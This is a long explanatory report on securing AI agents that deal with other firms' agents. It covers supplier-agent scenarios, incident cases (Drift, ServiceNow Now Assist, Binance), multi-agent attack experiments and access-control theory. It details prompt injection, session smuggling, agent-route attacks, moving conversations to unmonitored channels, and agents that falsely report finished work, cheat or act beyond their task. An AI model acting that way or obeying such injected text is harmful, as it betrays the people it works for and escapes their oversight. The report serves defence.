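An honest agent that bargains for its own side is hard to tell apart from a compromised one. A supplier's agent, for example, is supposed to get a good price and may hide how low it would go. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes worse conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, or behaving well over several deals and then cheating when the stakes are highest. An agent may do this even if its owner promised fair dealing, because it works out its strategy during the negotiation.

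Such conduct may breach a contract, but the agent is still bargaining over its own side's goods and prices. In attack A, the supplier's agent tries to get rival suppliers' bids, which no deal with the manufacturer would entitle it to see. The agent is also doing exactly what its owner wants, so "compromised" refers to the danger to the manufacturer, not to a fault in the agent.

### What a signature proves

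A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can verify. If the supplier signs its agent's card, the manufacturer can tell that the card came from the holder of the supplier's key and that nobody has altered it since. Signing each message gives the same assurance about that message.

A signature does not establish whose wishes the agent is carrying out. Suppose in attack B the thief misleads the supplier's agent instead of impersonating it. The agent requests the change of bank account and signs with the supplier's genuine key, so every identity check succeeds. Unit 42 recommends signed cards but concedes that they do not stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent.

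A card's contents are also only its owner's claims. The security company LevelBlue built a test in which a host agent gave each task to the agent whose card seemed most suitable. A rogue agent could exaggerate its abilities to win the tasks, receive the user's data along with them, and return false results. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates that a card can also carry instructions to the host agent, whose model reads the cards when it plans how to delegate. A signature on such a card would authenticate the instructions, but it would not make them harmless.

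Signatures are more useful after something has gone wrong. A firm that signs the record of its agent's actions can't later deny vouching for it, although Reid and colleagues note that this does not prove the actions took place. After attack B, a signed request would help the manufacturer show that the supplier's own agent asked for the change, which matters in a dispute over who bears the loss.

### How the supplier's agent could attack

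The simplest method is to put instructions in a reply. The intake agent asks when some parts will arrive. The supplier's agent gives a date and adds text that leads the intake agent to list the other bids. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, except that the intake agent asked for the message and will probably answer it.

In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated a slower method, which it named agent session smuggling. A user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passed the request to a hostile outside research assistant. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its instructions, a description of its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. The financial assistant's log contains 17 entries between the request and the final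 answer, all from exchanges the research assistant started, but an ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news.

In another demonstration, the research assistant sent what looked like additional requirements for the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. The attacker had to know beforehand which tools the financial assistant had, but could have learned this through the clarifying questions.

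The demonstrations show that gradual steering is possible, but Unit 42 gives no success rate for either attack and has not seen the method outside its own tests. It found no flaw in A2A itself, since any protocol that lets agents hold a long conversation would allow the same attacks.

The supplier's agent might first ask which format the manufacturer prefers for quotes, then which criteria matter most, and later how the current bids score on each. A filter that examines one message at a time would be unlikely to block any of these questions. Unit 42 suggests comparing each message with the conversation's original purpose and ending the session if the two diverge. That should work well against an order for shares in the middle of a request for news, but less well against a question about bids when the conversation is already about bids.

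A hostile agent can also do harm without giving any instructions. If the manufacturer relies on the supplier's agent for stock levels, that agent can report parts that do not exist, which may lead the intake agent to turn down a better offer. Resistance to injection does not protect against false stock reports or false prices in quotes.

The manufacturer also hands over data whenever it asks for work. To get a quote for a custom part, the intake agent has to send a drawing, which a compromised external agent can pass to a competitor. Reid and colleagues point out that the sender cannot reverse the transfer or control what the other agent does with the data.

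They also describe "substrate escape", in which an outsider gets an agent to continue the conversation on a channel that its owner does not control. In one case they cite, the security company Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from an attacker's Telegram bot through that connection. If the supplier's agent persuaded the intake agent to move to another service, the manufacturer's filters and logs would no longer cover their messages.

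Trust can also pass along a chain of agents. Suppose the supplier's agent asks a haulier's agent for a delivery date and forwards the answer. The manufacturer has vetted the supplier but not the haulier, yet the haulier's text reaches the intake agent under the supplier's name. An attacker can write instructions that tell each agent to pass them on to the next. Lee and Tiwari named this attack "prompt infection" in 2024.

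### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, thieves used a trusted outside chatbot without any of these methods. Many companies used the AI chatbot Drift on their websites and connected it to their customer records at Salesforce. To access those records, Drift held OAuth tokens, which let one program use another on a customer's behalf without a password.

According to The Record, investigators found that the attacker had access to a GitHub account belonging to Salesloft, Drift's owner, from March to June 2025. The attacker also got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other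 systems. On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google, found no flaw in Salesforce's platform. The tokens were valid, so Salesforce treated the requests as coming from an integration that its customers had approved. Nobody had to deceive the chatbot, so a model immune to prompt injection would not have helped. Strictly speaking, this was credential theft rather than a compromised agent, but it exploited the same kind of trust between companies.

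Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the stolen tokens. Google warned the public on 26 August. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens, which give programs access to its services. It saw no sign of misuse but replaced them all. Salesloft later replaced its credentials and cut privileges to the minimum each function needed.

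The customers could not have protected Salesloft's GitHub account, but they could have limited what the attacker could do next by keeping passwords and keys out of the records that Drift could reach.

### Experiments with a hostile agent in the group

Laws and colleagues measured how much damage one hostile agent does when agents delegate "hop by hop". Each agent does the part of a task it can handle and decides which agent gets the rest, so nobody has an overall plan. For example, a manufacturer's agent might ask a supplier's agent, which then asks a haulier's.

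In the experiment, four agents had to combine facts that no single agent had. They attempted 20 tasks five times each, with one randomly chosen agent hostile. The hostile agent had access to the task, the other agents' advertised abilities and whatever work reached it. It could send any message but could not forge messages from the other agents. The researchers tested gpt-6.1-sol and a weaker open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B.

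| What the hostile agent did | Tasks ruined, gpt-6.1-sol | Tasks ruined, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a false answer | 100% | 100% |
| Told another agent to give a false answer | 86% | 91% |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Rewrote the task | 100% | 100% |
| Altered the record of completed work | 43% | 56% |

These figures cover only tasks that the group had solved without an attacker, and only runs in which the task reached the hostile agent. With gpt-6.1-sol, the task reached that agent about 70 percent of the time, so rewriting the task ruined roughly 70 percent of solvable tasks overall.

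The rates of 100 percent are unsurprising, since an agent that gives the final answer can always give a false one. The 46 percent rate is more informative, because it means more than half of the false intermediate results did not make the final answer wrong. The Qwen figures are weaker evidence because that model solved only 38 of 100 runs without an attacker. Each percentage therefore rests on about 20 runs, some of which would probably have failed on a second try anyway.

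The hostile agent also asked other agents for their notes on earlier tasks. Agents running gpt-6.1-sol revealed 94 percent of the relevant notes, measured by how closely the stolen text matched the originals. Qwen agents revealed 55 percent, mainly because they refused more often. Yet gpt-6.1-sol protected its system prompt almost completely. Laws and colleagues think this is probably because it was trained to refuse such requests. A buyer's agent that refuses to reveal its system prompt may therefore still reveal its records of other suppliers.

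When the attacker collected notes from every agent in turn, the gpt-6.1-sol group still answered 90 percent of tasks correctly, compared with 91 percent without an attacker. A user who judged the system by its answers would not have noticed the theft. Other attacks wasted money. The hostile agent padded the task with text that every later agent had to read, which raised the amount of text the group processed to 7.7 times the normal level.

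Laws and colleagues also tested a way to identify the agent responsible for an attack. Each agent signs its message and includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous message, so nobody can alter or remove an earlier step unnoticed. Receiving agents that checked the whole chain caught rewritten tasks and altered records immediately. Some attacks followed the protocol, such as giving a false answer, and for these a language model analyzed the record afterwards to identify suspects. On average, the responsible agent was among those blamed in 98 percent of attacks.

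However, the researchers told this auditing model to assume that an attack had occurred, so the test does not measure how often the model would accuse an honest supplier after an ordinary mistake.

*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing multi-agent systems with 1,356 cases, each pairing an ordinary task with one of 28 attacks. The attacks aimed to hijack the system, disrupt its work or extract secrets. Some gave one agent a hostile role description, and others altered an agent's inputs or the messages it sent.

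Attack success rates varied widely between systems. With GPT-4o-mini on programming tasks, attackers hijacked MetaGPT and LLM Debate every time, but CAMEL only 20 percent of the time. On medical questions, the rates ranged from zero for CAMEL to 47 percent for AutoGen. CAMEL's low rates are partly due to its poor performance in general, since it solved only 14 percent of the programming tasks and 7 percent of the medical questions without any attack. An and colleagues suggest that it often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions as well.

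An and colleagues used only older models because of the cost, so their rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. Their comparisons may hold up better. In one test, they changed the agents' roles but kept the connections between them the same, and an attack that had succeeded almost every time mostly failed. A company therefore can't judge its exposure from a diagram of which agents exchange messages.

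They also found that a defence against one attack can make another more successful. Repeating the original task to the agents reduced hijacking of MetaGPT from 79 to 10 percent, but increased the theft of secrets from 60 to 72 percent. The attacker had embedded the request for secrets in the legitimate task, so the repetition reinforced both. A different defence, which cut each agent's output down to what the task required, reduced hijacking to zero and theft to 10 percent, but in another system, AgentVerse, it increased disruption from 60 to 74 percent.

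Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, gave their attacker a much weaker position. It had no agent of its own and no prior knowledge of the system. It could submit ordinary queries, read the final answers, and place text where an exposed agent would find it, such as on a web page. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker submits a harmless task with a survey attached, which asks every agent involved to describe its role.
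2. A language model combines the answers from several rounds into a map of who passes work to whom.
3. The attacker chooses a route from an exposed agent to one with the power to do damage.
4. The attacker plants text that looks like a legitimate subtask to each agent on the route.

In one example, a browsing agent picked up the text from the web page and passed it to a supervisor, which passed it to a planner. The planner then instructed a file manager, which had never read the page, to delete a file.

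To choose a route, Liang and colleagues give each agent i a contamination level Tᵢ between 0 and 1. At each step t, they average the previous levels of the agents that feed it, raise that average to a power p greater than 1 to obtain Iᵢ(t), and update the level:

Tᵢ(t) = Tᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − Tᵢ(t − 1)) · Iᵢ(t).

Suppose the attacker fully controls the intake agent, so its level is 1. If the records agent receives requests only from the intake agent, its own level reaches 1 in one step. If it also receives requests from an agent that stays clean, the average level of the two senders is 0.5. With p = 1.4, as in one of the paper's illustrations, the records agent's level is 0.5¹·⁴, or about 0.38, after one step and 0.61 after two. In this model, an independent source slows the contamination but does not stop it. The formula is a planning aid for the attacker and is not based on measurements of how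 agents behave.

The attack succeeded in 40 to 78 percent of cases on three frameworks, and in 85 percent of cases on two real applications, one for research and one for trading. Two older attacks, which had succeeded against single agents 37 to 77 percent of the time, never worked on the three frameworks. That comparison exaggerates the newer attack's advantage, because an attack on a single agent only had to make it click a pop-up or give a wrong answer, while an attack on a framework had to make it take a harmful action such as deleting a file.

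Many of these results depend on the attacker's position. Laws and colleagues placed the attacker inside the group, where the other agents treated its messages as work from a fellow member. The supplier's agent has that advantage only if the manufacturer lets it assign tasks to the intake agent. If the intake agent treats the supplier's messages only as offers, the rates in the table are probably too high. An and colleagues gave the attacker a different advantage by trying variants of their attacks on several systems and keeping the most effective ones.

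Liang and colleagues' attacker needed a system that answers questions about itself, which an agent that replies to suppliers may well do. Laws and colleagues did not let attackers cooperate, and An and colleagues assumed only one hostile agent. Their experiments may therefore underestimate the risk from collusion, because two suppliers' agents could vouch for each other's false claims.

### Agents from different organisations

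Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, by agreement or as a condition of using a marketplace. In an open environment, the agents share no such rules.

The manufacturer's own three agents fall under singular governance. A supplier's agent falls under federated governance if a contract covers how both sides' agents behave, and an unknown bidder's agent belongs to the open environment. The intake agent may receive messages from both, so the manufacturer can't assign one level of trust to every message that agent receives.

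Companies rarely connect their agents to other companies' agents yet. Reid and colleagues consulted some firms in 2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare even inside a single company. Their closest real example is Walmart, where Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers, but people still respond on the suppliers' side. For most buyers, a compromised supplier agent is a risk to plan for before connecting to one.

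Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 attempted injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, including 60 copies of a post by one author. Another investigation found that anyone could edit existing posts there without logging in, so a post could become hostile after somebody had checked it. These findings don't establish how many agents obeyed, but a company whose agent gathers market news from an open site like this should expect it to encounter hostile text routinely.

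Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of almost 90 agents each. This matters for buyers that rely on reputation, because fifty agents that recommend a supplier may all belong to that supplier. This is called a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues propose tying each agent to a verified owner, so that a reputation system can disregard recommendations that all come from the same owner.

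### What one firm can do alone

For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who is in a position to act. Applied to the supplier's agent, their controls and Unit 42's divide roughly as follows:

| Problem | What the manufacturer can do alone | What needs agreement with others |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and gradual steering | Keep a separate session for each supplier; accept only fixed fields where possible | A common message format with agreed meanings |
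| Misuse of data | Send only what the task needs | Limits on further use, and a joint plan for leaks |
| Unauthorised commitments | Have a person confirm them through a separate channel | A period in which either side can cancel |
| A partner that someone has taken over | Limit the value of automated dealings; test against a simulated hostile supplier | Prompt warnings and joint tests |
| Finding out who caused a loss | Keep its own logs | Shared identities and signed records |

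The manufacturer can apply the most important controls against attacks A and B by itself. Separate sessions prevent a hostile agent from reaching rivals' bids. An employee can confirm a change of bank account by calling the supplier on a number already on file. Unit 42 considers confirmation through a channel the model cannot influence the most effective defence against session smuggling. Such confirmation works equally well when the supplier's agent is genuine and its signature is valid.

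A firm can also install filters on its own, but they are a weaker choice. An and colleagues tried a detector for injected prompts in three systems, and it did not reduce hijacking in any of them. Reid and colleagues also suggest having another program paraphrase incoming messages, which may break up hidden instructions. But if a thief politely asks to change a bank account, the paraphrased message will still contain that request.

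Agreement between companies matters most for finding out that a partner has been compromised. Drift's customers depended on Salesloft to tell them about the stolen tokens, and its alert came 12 days after the thefts began. A contract can require a supplier to report a takeover of its agent within hours, but the supplier has to notice the takeover first. Signed records also depend on partners' cooperation. If the haulier in the earlier example does not sign its messages, the manufacturer can trace a false delivery date only as far as the supplier.

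Cancellation periods also need the other side's consent. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer could have prevented this alone by making the agent check again before committing, but it needs the seller or the marketplace to undo the deal once it is closed.

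A large manufacturer can write such terms into its suppliers' contracts. A small one that buys from a global supplier probably has to accept the supplier's terms, and with an unknown bidder there may be no contract. In that situation, Reid and colleagues advise treating every outside agent as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems, and giving one's own agent a narrow task with few tools.

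## Why an authorised agent can still act without authority

Even a narrow task gives an agent some authority, and an outsider may be able to use it. This has been known in computer security since 1988 as the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority.

### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which he calls a "nearly true story". The events took place about eleven years before the paper at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

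The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence for that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files unprotected, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with good reasons to write there. The code was correct until somebody granted the compiler its licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its customer and its licence, and no way to specify to the operating system which one to apply.

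Tymshare's first repair was a command that let a program "switch hats". When the compiler wrote debugging output, it could now ask to open the file with only the customer's authority, and a request for the billing file would fail. Hardy found this clumsy because some programs soon needed more than two sets of authority. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and grant permission to use it. A customer can pass the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he has none for the billing file.

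### Whose rights, and whose words

An AI agent can fail in the same way as the compiler. In the supplier example, suppose a trainee at the manufacturer is not allowed to see the bids but can chat with the intake agent, which has access to them. If the trainee asks for the lowest bid and the agent answers, the agent has used a permission that the trainee lacks. Hardy's first repair prevents this. The agent uses the trainee's permissions whenever it works for the trainee, so the lookup fails.

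Suppose the user is the purchasing manager, who may read every bid and write to every supplier. She asks the agent to answer the day's quotes, and one of them contains attack A. Restricting the agent to her rights does not stop the attack, because those rights are enough to carry it out. The supplier never logs in, so the system never checks what the supplier may see. EchoLeak worked the same way, since Copilot searched with the employee's rights.

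Capabilities help with this second problem only as far as the manager can choose them in advance. If the agent has to compare the offers and then reply, she must give it both the bids and a way to write to the supplier. Hardy's compiler could always distinguish debugging output from its other writes, because a programmer had written separate code for it. A model's output, including whom it writes to, depends on a single context that includes the supplier's words.

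*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of models. It distinguishes a delegation graph from a provenance graph. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, such as from the manager to the intake agent. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow, such as from a supplier's email through the agent's context into a reply. When an agent calls a tool, the system should check the delegation graph for what authority is available and the provenance graph for whether the content behind the request is allowed to use that authority. An inbox belongs to both graphs, because the agent needs permission to open it and hostile text arrives through it. RBAC covers part of the delegation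 graph and none of the provenance graph.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) formally defines what it means for a conventional program to be free of confused deputy attacks. It relates this definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted operations.

### ServiceNow's Now Assist

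In 2025, Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, showed how an attacker can exploit agents that work with the correct user's rights. He targeted Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform companies use for helpdesk tickets and other internal work. He deployed two built-in agents that only an administrator could use. One categorises and summarises tickets, and the other reads, creates and updates records. He also created an ordinary account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

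1. From the ordinary account, Costello filed a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the contents of a different, confidential ticket into this one before finishing its task, and to enlist other agents if it could not do so itself.
2. The administrator set the categorising agent to work on the new ticket.
3. The categorising agent enlisted the record-management agent, and the confidential text ended up in the new ticket.
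4. The ordinary user opened the ticket, which was his own, and read it.

The access lists worked throughout. They stopped the ordinary user from opening the confidential ticket but let the agents open it, because Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of whoever started the interaction, in this case an administrator. That default solves Hardy's problem, but here it let a low-privilege user exploit an administrator's rights. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and had records sent out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

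Nobody had to connect the two agents, because agents that a company publishes to the same channel join one team and can discover each other by default. A component called the Orchestrator looks for the team member best suited to a task. An administrator who reviewed only the categorising agent's tools would have seen little risk.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that all this behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, and it gives no success rate for the attacks. The attacks require tools that run without a person's approval. Even so, they show that a confidential record can reach someone with no right to it while all the permission checks work as designed.

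### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's AI tools played a part. The published record does not show that the thieves used prompt injection.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises the company's initial report. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a fake job and downloaded malicious code. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) adds that this code was disguised as an interview assignment and replaced a genuine development tool with one that took commands from the attackers.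 On 20 October, they used this engineer's computer "plus an internal AI tool" to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions.

These accounts don't say what the AI tool did, and at least three explanations fit. The attackers may have used the engineer's account to make the tool do things the engineer could already do, which would be impersonation. The tool may have had rights that the engineer lacked, which would make it a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. Or the attackers may have planted text that the tool read while working for the wallet developers, and only this last case would be indirect prompt injection.

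In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the novelty was that the victim had AI. He said the other steps were classic and didn't require a model. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and is having an independent expert review its response. Until someone publishes how the tool was used, the theft is good evidence that an internal AI tool can extend an intruder's reach, but it doesn't show how often injected text succeeds.

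### Why roles alone cannot prevent the harm

The case against relying on RBAC alone does not need Binance. It rests on four premises:

1. The process must read content that outsiders write.
2. Such content sometimes determines what an agent requests.
3. RBAC decides from the subject, its roles, the operation and the object, so it must treat an honest request and a hijacked one with the same values alike.
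4. Any role that is useful for the job permits some harmful request.

If content from outsiders reaches an agent and sometimes determines its requests, an attacker will sometimes get the agent to request something harmful that its role permits. Role-based access control (RBAC) alone cannot prevent this harm, because it cannot block the request without also blocking identical requests made for legitimate reasons.

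Attack B makes this concrete. Compare it with an ordinary day on which the supplier really has changed banks:

| Entry in the access log | Honest run | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent, as bid handler, sends a request to the records agent: allowed | A buyer has phoned the supplier, confirmed the new account and told the agent to pass it on | A thief's email poses as the finance department and tells the agent to pass on a new account |
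| Records agent, as register editor, updates the supplier's bank details: allowed | The account belongs to the supplier | The account belongs to the thief |
| Payments agent, as payer, pays an approved invoice for 9,400 euros: allowed | The supplier gets its money | The thief gets it |

The left-hand column is the whole log, and it is the same in both runs. Recording the account number would not help, because nobody can tell from the number who opened the account. No assignment of roles can allow the honest update and refuse the attack, because CheckAccess receives the same session, operation and object in both runs and so must return the same result. The administrator could stop the attack by removing the records agent's permission to change bank details, but that would also stop the honest update.

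Siu and colleagues make the point more general by dividing the context in which an agent acts into six parts: the user's prompt, the record of the run, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the list of authenticated sources, and a graph of who may access what. Traditional access control corresponds to the last of these. In one of their examples, the same instruction to delete a particular file is routine tidying in one run and sabotage in another, and only the rest of the context distinguishes them. They conclude that security is a relation between an action and its context. A check based only on the action and the permissions cannot reliably distinguish the two cases.

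The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Each premise is open to objection.

### Forms instead of free text

The process may not need to read outsiders' prose. The manufacturer could require suppliers to enter a part number, a price and a delivery date on a web page, and a conventional program could reject anything that is not a number or a date. Suppliers could change their bank account on a separate page with its own login. No language model would read suppliers' text, so they could not use it to inject instructions. The manufacturer could then follow Clark and Wilson's rule for outside data again.

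This objection holds when a company can list in advance everything it needs to know from outsiders. In those cases the company should use forms, and many agents now read mail that a form could have replaced.

But forms tend to acquire a free-text field. ForcedLeak and Costello's attack on Now Assist both arrived through a description field. Without such a field, a supplier cannot use the form to explain why parts will be late or how a substitute differs from the part in the drawing. Somebody has to read these explanations, and companies buy agents largely so that employees do not have to. A form also does not ensure that its contents are true. A thief who has stolen a supplier's portal password can enter a new account number that passes validation.

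### Better models and deceived employees

Some newer models resist injected instructions much better, so content from outsiders determines agents' requests less often than it used to. Employees can be tricked too, as when the Binance thieves deceived one engineer with a search advertisement and another with a fake chief executive on a video call. Companies have always given roles to people who can be deceived, and nobody concluded that role-based access control was inadequate for people. One objection is therefore that replacing a purchasing clerk with a model that is harder to fool would make the company safer without any new controls.

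This is a serious point, and it limits the argument to the claim that RBAC cannot rule the harm out. Whether the harm is likely, and whether agents are worse than the staff they replace, remain open questions. The benchmarks described earlier cannot settle the second because they compare models only with one another. A company with a well-tested model and small sums at stake might reasonably accept the remaining risk, as it accepts the risk that a clerk will lose a cheque.

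Companies backed up employees' role-based permissions with other controls, such as separating duties and phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details. Criminals' success with business email compromise is a reason to keep those controls. An agent that takes over a clerk's work without the confirmation call is less protected than the clerk was, even if it is somewhat harder to fool.

Low success rates are also only limited reassurance against attackers who keep trying. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026. The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft that succeeded, but North Korea denies it. The version of attack B in which the thief simply makes a polite request needs no injection.

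### Checking where a request came from

The premise about the information available to the check is the easiest to dispute, because it is true only of RBAC. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) bases decisions on attributes of the subject, the object, the action and the environment, and a company may define whatever attributes it likes. The manufacturer could add the request's origin as an attribute and allow a change of bank details only if the request originated with an employee in finance. In the honest run the origin is a buyer who speaks for finance, and in attack B it is an email from outside, so the check can allow the first request and refuse the second.

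This accepts that RBAC is not enough and shows what it lacks. Whether ABAC does better depends on what sets the origin attribute. The thief's email poses as a message from the finance department, so it can lead the intake agent to report "finance" if the agent sets the attribute itself. Software outside the model therefore has to set it.

That software can record everything that entered the intake agent's context, but identifying which part caused the request is still an open problem. The safe policy is to trust each request only as much as the least trusted thing the agent has read. Under that policy the check refuses attack B. It also refuses the honest request if the intake agent read the supplier's letter about the new account before the buyer confirmed it, which is the natural order of events, so the check again fails to distinguish the two runs.

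Refusing both is a much better mistake than allowing both. The manufacturer can fix it by having the buyer enter the confirmation directly in the register, without involving any agent that has read a supplier's mail. ABAC then protects the account, but only because the company has rebuilt the process so that the origin of a request is known. That information must also stay attached to the request as it passes between agents. In Costello's test, the record-management agent received its work from another agent on the same team, so a rule that checked only the immediate sender would have identified a trusted agent acting for an administrator.

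Some other attributes can be checked without knowing where an instruction came from. A rule could hold any payment to an account that changed in the last 30 days until someone has confirmed the change. This would also delay payments to honest suppliers, who may complain. The rule works if someone confirms the change by phone during the 30 days, but a thief can wait it out if the payment is released automatically on day 31.

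### Ever narrower roles

The remaining objection is that a useful role need not permit serious harm. Instead of having one intake agent read every bid and write to every supplier, the manufacturer could split the work among a dozen agents, each with so few permissions that an attacker who compromised one would gain almost nothing. AppOmni recommends a version of this for Now Assist, in which separate teams contain only the agents needed for one task.

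Splitting roles greatly reduces what an attack can achieve, as AppOmni says, but a company has to check that each role is as narrow as it looks. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested this on three programming agents in *AuthorityLens*. They listed 599 outcomes that a company might care about, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest groups of participants (people or models) that could bring it about under a given setting.

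The name of an agent's role can be a poor guide to what the agent can do. OpenCode, one of the three, has a setting called Plan in which the main agent may not use the ordinary editing tool. The same 537 outcomes were possible in Plan as in Build, the setting for getting work done, and a single participant could achieve each of them. The agent in Plan could still change files from its command line, and it could also hand the job to another agent. Gemini CLI's Plan setting removes the command line altogether, and only 76 outcomes remained possible.

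Adding agents can also give a false sense of security. Chen and colleagues distinguish authority separation, in which an outcome requires both the new agent and the old one, from authority replication, in which the new agent can achieve the outcome by itself. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, helper agents have as much authority as the main agent that starts them. If a company splits one agent into five in this way, an attacker who compromises any one of them gains the original agent's full authority.

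The three agents in the supplier example would do well on such a test. Paying a supplier's money into a new account requires both the records agent and the payments agent, so this outcome has genuine separation by Chen and colleagues' measure. Attack B still succeeds because one email triggers both agents. The measure counts how many participants an outcome requires, not whether they judge independently. In Codex, it gives the same score to the setting where a person reviews the agent's requests and the setting where another model does.

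There is also a limit to how narrow a role can be. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so some role must allow changes to bank details, and attack B uses that permission. The manufacturer could stop the attack by allowing only a single change, for a named supplier and to a specified account, provided that someone trustworthy fills in the details. But such a permission applies to one task, and an organisation cannot create a role for each task before it knows what the tasks will be.

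### What roles still prevent

RBAC is still necessary. Although it cannot detect whether an agent has been hijacked, it limits what the agent can do, whatever the attacker writes.

Segal counts an over-broad permission to deploy software among the steps of the Binance theft. In late November, co-CEO Yi He said the exchange had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would again limit employees to the information their jobs require (EconoTimes, *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push*, 2026). Neither statement shows that tighter roles would have stopped the thieves, who had the credentials of people with access to the wallets.

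To assess how much a hijacked agent could do, an administrator must count its own permissions and those of every other agent that will act on its requests. The intake agent has no right to change a bank account, but it can get one changed by sending a request to the records agent. In Costello's test, the categorising agent's reach included whatever the other agents on its team could do with an administrator's rights.

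A role also limits each operation rather than the total. If the real supplier sends twelve invoices for 9,000 euros each before it complains that nobody has paid, the thief collects 108,000 euros, and every payment stays below the 10,000 euro limit. Surapani and colleagues call a limit on such totals an aggregation bound and name it as one of the main gaps in existing mechanisms.

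## Limiting an agent's authority to its task

A cap on total payments does not prevent a single payment that is within an agent's permissions but outside its task. In an example from OpenAI that involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew the subscription so that it can continue its work. Its permissions may cover the vendor and the amount, but a renewal is a contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. An employee would recognise the new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop because the payment matches none of its rules.

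OpenAI recommends task-scoped authorisation, which limits permission to the actions, resources and time that one task needs. For example, an agent may pay routine invoices but need someone else's approval for a new commitment. Thomas and Sandhu designed such permissions in 1997, and several groups have now built them for AI agents.

### Three checks on one request

In attack B, the records agent calls a tool that replaces a supplier's bank account. The call contains the supplier's name and the new account number. The manufacturer can check it at three levels:

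| Check | What it decides | Effect on attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Whether the records agent can use the update tool at all | None, because it needs the tool for honest updates |
| Task | Whether the current task includes changing this supplier's bank details | Stops the attack if the task is something else, such as comparing quotes |
| Call | Whether this account number is one the manufacturer has confirmed | Stops the attack even during a genuine task to change this supplier's account |

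Mellafe Zuvic uses "capability gating" for the check on tools and "per-call authorisation" for the check on the call. Per-call authorisation must run outside the model, on the actual values, before the tool does anything. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as transferring 100 dollars to Bob. Under OAuth, a bank can ask its customer whether an agent may make transfers, but it does not learn from the answer how much the agent may transfer, to whom or how often.

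OpenAI describes how a company can carry the limits of a task from one system to the next. In the supplier example, it could work like this:

1. The purchasing manager asks the intake agent to compare the quotes for an order of bearings. The manufacturer's software issues a task token, a signed record of who started the task, which agent is working on it and what it may do. This one covers reading the bids for the order and replying to the bidders.
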